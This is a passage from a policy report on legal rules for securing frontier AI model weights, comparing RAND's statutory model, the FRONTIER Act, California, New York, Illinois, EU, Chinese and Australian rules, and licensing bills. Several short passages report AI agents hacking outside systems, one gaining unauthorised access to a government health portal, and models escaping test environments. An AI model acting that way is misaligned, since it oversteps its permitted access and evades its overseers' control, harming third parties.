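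An outcome-based version might require that nobody could copy the weights in less than a month without the company noticing. This rule would still work if compression improved, because the company would have to adjust its defences to keep meeting it. It also lets the company choose the cheapest method that works. But somebody has to judge whether the method works, and two competent auditors may disagree. The company must analyse its weaknesses and write a security plan, and the regulator needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

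Mitch and colleagues found prescriptive rules mostly where the organisations covered work in similar ways or where a lapse would have serious consequences. Businesses that process payment cards, for example, handle the same kind of data and can follow the same detailed instructions. Outcome-based rules suit more varied sites. A fence may protect an isolated chemical plant, but on an open university campus it makes more sense to control access to the one building that holds dangerous chemicals.

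Either kind of rule can be tiered by risk, with stricter requirements for the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Tiers spare small companies the full burden, but legislators then need a way to measure risk. For AI models, they usually use a compute threshold.

AI developers' systems differ, which favours outcome-based rules. Few developers are at the frontier, so a regulator can read each one's security plan closely, which it would not have time to do for a million hospitals, clinics and insurers.

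### RAND's statutory model

RAND's statutory model, which Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI, combines all of these approaches. Congress would pass a law giving CAISI, under a new name, the power to set security requirements, inspect companies and punish violations. It would stay inside the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the thresholds between tiers. Mitch and colleagues offer these as examples:

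| Tier | Computation used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Below 10²³ FLOP | Register models, meet the baseline prescriptive standards, certify its own compliance |
| Medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Write a security plan that meets the baseline, undergo an audit every year |
| High risk | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Write a plan that also meets outcome-based standards against state attackers, undergo regular audits and government penetration tests, report continuously |

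FLOP here means floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training.

The baseline would draw on standards that NIST had yet to write, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that it could roughly match SL3. If no company met SL3 in mid-2025, the whole industry would have been in violation on the first day. The lowest tier also has no lower limit. Taken literally, it would require a university group with a small model to register and install controls designed to stop criminal syndicates, so Congress would probably need to add an exemption.

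At its highest tier, the sample outcome-based standard requires companies to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from stealing or tampering with weights, but the intended level is only SL3 to SL4. A statute would have to make that limit explicit, or a company could be in violation for falling short of SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024.

Companies would have to report significant incidents, such as unauthorised access or stolen data, to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering them. Every quarter they would report lesser incidents, including failed intrusions, and how quickly they had detected and responded to them. They would also submit the results of regular scans for known software flaws. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the security plan with actual practice. For the highest tier, attack teams from the NSA or CISA would try to break in, and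 employees could report violations confidentially with legal protection against retaliation.

When an inspection found a problem, the regulator would normally begin with a corrective plan. A company might get 90 days to fix a moderate problem and 30 days for a critical one, with monthly progress calls. Only if it missed the plan's requirements would fines follow:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for each moderate violation, such as late incident reports or gaps in documentation
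- $500,000 to $10 million for significant violations, such as repeated failure to install core controls
- $10 million and up for critical violations, such as systemic failure or wilful negligence, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million until the company fixes the problem

The regulator could also name the company publicly or, for severe or repeated violations, halt its training or deployment of frontier models. Starting with repairs makes sense when nobody has exploited a weak control, but less sense after a theft, because a corrective plan cannot recover the stolen weights.

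### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar structure. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", which they had lacked during the export restrictions a month earlier.

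A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. Each framework must explain how the company protects its nonpublic weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company was following its framework. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to weights. Anthropic's proposal would give them 15 days to report stolen or maliciously altered weights.

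The FRONTIER Act doesn't say how secure the weights must be. If the under secretary wrote demanding minimum requirements, the bill would work much like RAND's model. If companies only had to describe their security, each would in effect write its own standard and be legally bound to follow it.

The sponsors also want uniform national rules to replace differing state laws. Anthropic and ARI both reply that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules are strong. A weak federal statute that displaced stronger state rules could leave the weights less secure.

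Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Broad proposals have struggled in the states as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts California's defunct SB 1047, which would have covered computing providers and auditors, with later state laws that bind only developers.

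### Which models a threshold catches

A developer can estimate its training computation with a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

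6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That puts it in the middle tier of RAND's model, where the developer needs a security plan and a yearly audit but does not have to withstand state attackers. The other proposals would treat the same model differently:

| Proposal | Computation | Size of company | Is this model above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's statutory model | Tiers divided at 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP | No threshold | Middle tier |
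| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Yes, if the company is large enough |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | No |
| FRONTIER Act, duty to publish a framework | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No |

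Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the computation to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of either would put this larger model above the threshold. Without that clause, a developer could do the last part of training separately and stay exempt.

Computation is easy to count, but it's an imperfect measure of danger. ARI points out that better algorithms may let a model match today's frontier models with less computation, and wants regulators to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. The FRONTIER Act has a serious flaw because it lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improved, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

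The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes placing duties on the company instead of on each model. This suits security particularly well, because an intruder breaks into a company's network, which may hold several models along with the code and data for the next one. ARI, Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act partly adopt this approach by adding financial thresholds.

### What the fines would cost

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a fixed share of its annual revenue, for example 2 per cent. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the cap is $200 million. The fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, so the company reaches the cap after 38 days. If it first had 30 days under a corrective plan, it reaches the cap 68 days after the plan starts.

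Once fines reach their limit, a company that keeps violating the rules incurs no further fines. The regulator would then have to rely on its power to halt operations, which would cost the company much more. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $27 million a day, more than five times the daily fine.

The cap protects small companies, but also well-funded ones with little revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and several billion dollars from investors would owe at most $2 million, less than the opening fine for a critical violation. A cap tied to spending on AI would fit such companies better.

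The FRONTIER Act sets a lower daily rate, up to $1 million a day per violation, but its penalty clause has no revenue cap. One continuing violation could cost up to $38 million after 38 days and $365 million after a year. For the $10 billion company, the penalty under the bill would be smaller than under RAND's model for a short delay but could be larger for a long one.

### RAND's comparison and its evidence

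Mitch and colleagues compared their statutory model with three weaker arrangements: security conditions for selling AI to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help. They rated how well each would keep the burden on industry down, which the last column turns into the size of the burden:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
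|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

The statutory model scores highest on security and compliance mainly because it covers every high-risk developer and the regulator can punish those that refuse to comply. A voluntary scheme has to keep its demands modest or companies will stay out. But Mitch and colleagues warn that under a statute, companies that had little part in writing the rules may do only the minimum, and officials may lack the expertise to keep the rules current. An industry body might find cheaper controls that work just as well, since more demanding controls do not always make a system safer.

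They based these judgements on case studies of American security regimes, a review of published research, and 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. The paper's text mentions seven regimes, but a table lists eight, covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. Some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

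Mitch and colleagues concluded from the cases that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks and workable enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common. But they had too little public data on how well the covered organisations protected themselves to draw a firm conclusion about which approach produces the best security. The "high" rating for statutory standards is therefore a prediction from the design of the law. The researchers think strict government rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements may be more suitable if the risks are moderate.

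## What AI laws in force require on security

The European Union and three American states have already passed laws on the security of AI models, while RAND's statutory model and the FRONTIER Act are only proposals. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois act do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU requires companies to secure their models adequately, while the states require them to publish their own security plans and follow them.

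### The clause that three states share

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

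The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the thresholds and the clause almost word for word. New York's act differs slightly in that it requires the company to describe its practices "in detail". The state's governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

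The clause covers theft and tampering, and leaves misuse through ordinary accounts to other parts of the framework. None of the three acts defines "unreleased". The term probably means weights that the company has not offered for download, including those behind a public chatbot. It could also be read more narrowly to mean the weights of models that are not yet in public use, in which case the clause would not cover the most widely used products. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by referring to nonpublic weights.

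### A plan that binds the company that wrote it

The state laws don't specify a level of protection. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that a July 2025 draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans, and the final text doesn't either. But SB 53 requires more than disclosure. A large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

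If a company's framework promises that no employee can read the weights directly, and an engineer turns out to have a copy, the company has broken the law. A competitor that promised only "appropriate access controls" could have the same lapse, and it could be hard to show that it broke the law. Cautious company lawyers therefore have reason to keep the promises few and vague.

A few provisions limit this. The company must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. It can still lower its own standard, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after a material change. No official has to approve the new version or the justification.

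Companies may also redact what they need to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is reasonable because a full account of the defences would help a thief. But disclosure works by letting customers, researchers and journalists judge a company, and they are likely to see the least about how it secures its model weights.

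The frameworks are also meant only to manage "catastrophic risks", defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a human directs it. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or has escaped the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a criminal gang steers a stolen model through a hospital network would thus fall outside the definition, although this is one of the more likely ways to misuse stolen weights.

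The revenue test also leaves a gap because, like RAND's cap on fines, it favours well-funded start-ups with little revenue. They need no framework, however large their models are. They must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but SB 53's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied this too.

### When a company must report stolen weights

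Under all three state laws, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was harmed, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to tell the state. If an attacker later used the copy and someone died as a result, the duty would begin once the developer discovered the connection. The developer might never discover it, because it can't monitor a stolen copy.

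California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Quick reports are most useful before anyone is hurt, when officials could still warn hospitals or look for the thief, but the definition excludes those reports.

California's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 did not keep, including cybersecurity protections before training began, yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10 per cent of the cost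 of computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If that computation cost $78 million, the estimate RAND cited for training GPT-4, the maximum fines under SB 1047 would have been $7.8 million for a first violation and $23.4 million for later ones.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers keeps part of the wider view of theft, since it also counts theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. That definition determines which employees the chapter protects, so the chapter should cover engineers who guard the weights. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

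### What New York and Illinois add

New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so it isn't a security review. But the department can write rules, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department could require developers to describe precisely how they protect their model weights. It is less clear whether it could also set a minimum level of protection, because the act only requires developers to describe their protections and follow that description.

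Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect in 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on what the audit finds.

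The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require that the review take place at its own offices. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state.

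This closes part of the gap in California's law, since someone outside the company will check whether it follows its framework. The audit does not improve the framework, so a company with a weak one could still pass, and an official who read only the redacted copy might not be able to tell how weak the framework was.

### The European duty and its voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. A provider may try to rebut the presumption.

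The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "adequate" is vague, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies much of what it means. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Companies that sign can point to the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse must convince the Commission by other means that their security is adequate. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but neither decision released the company from Article 55. Following the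 code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the act reserves for formal European standards.

A company that signs the code must first state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then adopts the code's safeguards, such as encryption and strict control over access to the weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. This resembles RAND's method of choosing an attacker first and safeguards second, and the required attackers are close to those of SL3. But the code doesn't set a RAND level as a minimum, and a company has some room to argue that it need not plan for the most capable states. A company can also leave a model out of the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, since a thief would gain little.

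Article 55 requires providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights even if no one is injured. A European regulator could therefore learn of a theft that the company had no duty to report in California.

CSIS compared state and international frameworks and found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting model weights. Those frameworks do cover security, but the comparison doesn't distinguish a duty to describe one's security from a duty to make it adequate.

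### China's general security rules

China relies more on general cybersecurity law, which is also more prescriptive. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators to grade their computer systems on a five-step scale, according to the damage a breach could do, and to install the safeguards for that grade. A licensed assessor must regularly test systems in the third grade and above. These rules cover an AI developer's servers as they do any other company's. Amendments in force since January 2026 added an article on AI that provides for closer risk monitoring and security supervision but does not specifically require developers to protect model weights.

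China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and much of the assessment concerns the content a model may produce. The measures don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and they contain no clause on model weights. A Chinese laboratory's duty to protect an unreleased model from theft would therefore come from the general grading rules.

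### One model under four laws

The model from the previous section, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the European and American thresholds. Its developer has $10 billion in annual revenue. If this is the company's largest model, only the EU act covers it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines a year later |
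| Computation | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Company's revenue | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No threshold |
| Duty on weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | Ensure adequate protection |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition | 72 hours, on the same condition | Without undue delay; five days under the code |
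| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Largest fine in this example | None | None | None | $300 million |

The European maximum equals about 11 days of the company's revenue.

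Suppose the company trains the larger model from that section. Fine-tuning brings its training compute just above 10²⁶ FLOP, so all four laws apply once their start dates have passed. If the company failed to follow the security part of its framework, a first violation could cost it up to $1 million in each of the three states. The $3 million total is less than three hours of the company's revenue and a hundredth of the European maximum.

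A determined attorney general might count one lapse as many violations, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day or each server counts separately. But the law has no daily fine like the one in the FRONTIER Act. To reach the $200 million at which RAND's model would cap this company's fines, California would need to prove 200 violations and win the maximum fine for each. At least for developers of this size, SB 53 therefore depends heavily on their concern for their reputation.

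### California's first year

SB 53 did not cover the best-known AI security incidents of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems, and one of the incidents involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the act did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considered its narrower scope a mistake. The act's definitions suggest why the hack was not covered, since a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

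Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. A lawsuit followed in mid-November. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI also obstructed the state's investigations.

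California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, calling it a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026) and accusing it of deceptive safety claims. A state can bring both claims under general law, so the suit suggests that California will act against a frontier developer but is weaker evidence that SB 53 gave it the means.

No official figures on incidents exist yet. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. The reports need not include a theft of weights that causes no injuries, so a summary with no thefts would not show that the weights were safe.

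The fullest study of SB 53 so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check the claims. In November, more than ten months after the law took effect, the study still treated basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It concluded that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

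That finding supports a criticism ARI made before the law took effect. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group objected that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The two positions are compatible if disclosure is a first stage, which is how California has begun to treat it.

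In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, but neither makes the proposed baseline binding. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, so they reflect doubts about disclosure in general more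 than any known failure to protect weights.

### Australia's plan

An incident involving an OpenAI agent also prompted new rules in Australia. In June 2026 the agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory duties for developers of the most sophisticated models, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

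Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation and report significant incidents quickly. They would also publish safety and security frameworks and update their practices as standards change. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with civil penalties.

The plan is closer to the European approach than to the Californian one because it makes security controls a duty separate from the published framework. The government does not expect to introduce the legislation until early 2027, and it has not decided which models the law will cover, how large the penalties will be, or how strong the controls must be.

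## The case for government approval before release

The European and American laws in force let a developer release a frontier model without prior approval, and penalise the developer later if it broke the rules. A licensing law would require the developer to show a public authority that its model is safe enough before release, whereas a regulator that can only ban models has to prove that a model is dangerous. American law already requires such licences for nuclear reactors, and several members of Congress want a similar rule for the most capable AI models.

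### Harm that nobody can recall

The main argument for a licence is that some harm is irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, no later order can retrieve the copies. If an intruder has used a model to get into a water company's network, suspending the intruder's account with the developer does not remove them from the network. A fine also cannot make up for a disaster that costs far more than the developer would have to pay. RAND's suggested cap on fines would limit the penalty to $200 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

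The argument is stronger when the potential disaster is larger. Suppose a fifth of this developer's revenue depends on its new model, so a 30-day review costs it about $164 million. To justify that cost, reviews would have to prevent a $1 billion disaster in about one of every six releases, but a $100 billion disaster in only about one of every 600. The one-fifth share is invented, and the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Still, it explains why advocates usually want licences only for the most dangerous models.

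OpenAI once advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is now licensing's most prominent supporter. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI models, like those the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level and independent examiners inside the companies.

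Others want much of this without requiring a licence. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, including deployment inside the company that developed them.

### What the bills would do

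Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an early version in September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and keep a system out of interstate commerce until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The fine for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists licensing among the options. MIRI, a research institute that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, supports the bill.

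The American AI Security Act, which reached Congress on 18 September 2026, would make review by the National Security Agency (NSA) mandatory (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The NSA already decides which models the June order covers, so the bill would keep the same reviewer, but developers could no longer decline review. The agency is well qualified to judge hacking ability but much less qualified to judge biological risks. It also collects software flaws for its own espionage, which gives it a reason not to disclose some of the flaws a new model finds.

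Three more proposals followed in November and December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime, and the government could block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest approval requirement, because no advanced model could be released without government permission. Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would, in effect, formalise the Trump administration's existing practice.

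The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

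Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. It adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Jay Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

| Proposal | Main demand | Who tests | Who can stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
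| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it finds a model dangerous | Stronger laws survive |
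| Great American AI Act draft | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Licensed independent organisations, twice a year | No approval step | Three-year bar on laws about model development |

These proposals are less ambitious than they look about protecting models from theft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, but not thieves who break in and copy a model. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not mention the theft of model weights either. A government standard under the SAFE AI Act could cover it, but testing what a model can do does not show how well the company guards the weights.

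Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the law in March 2027, those duties would start in September 2028. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow about fourteenfold during the delay.

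### Emergency powers as an alternative

Some legislators would let companies release models freely but give the government a way to switch them off. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Anthropic circulated a narrower version in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could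 pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The word "imminent" supports that objection, because a model that could help a criminal group six months after release might be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk on the day officials have to decide. On the other hand, the government had shut off two of Anthropic's products on evidence it never published, and a high threshold would protect other developers from the same treatment.

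### Would state laws survive?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, relied heavily on preemption. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still have enforced laws on how people use finished models, such as rules on deepfakes. In exchange, the draft would have required developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits.

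The draft's bar on state laws covered laws about any model, while most of its federal duties covered only the largest developers, so smaller ones could have ended up with no specific rules on development. The bar would probably also have suspended California's requirement that developers publish and follow a plan for securing weights. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state laws.

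Supporters of preempting state AI laws want to spare companies fifty sets of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the July version of the act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". That version had narrower preemption than the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By December, none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws.

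The drawback of letting states go further than federal licensing is that a company could win federal approval and still face a shutdown order in California. Nuclear law avoids this problem because, as the Supreme Court held in 1983, only the federal government regulates the radiological safety of reactors, although states may refuse new plants on economic grounds. Legislators who cite reactors as their model but keep state AI laws are therefore adopting only part of that model.

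Any of the bills that do not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. That Congress may be friendlier, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But neither majority is large enough to override a veto from Trump, and only one of the three main proposals, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

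### How a reactor gets and keeps its licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a federal licence. Before granting one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that the plant will adequately protect public health and national security. On the traditional route, the owner needs one permit to build and a second to operate. The NRC can renew an operating licence, which lasts up to 40 years, and can suspend or revoke it if, for example, the owner lied in the application or broke the licence's terms. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

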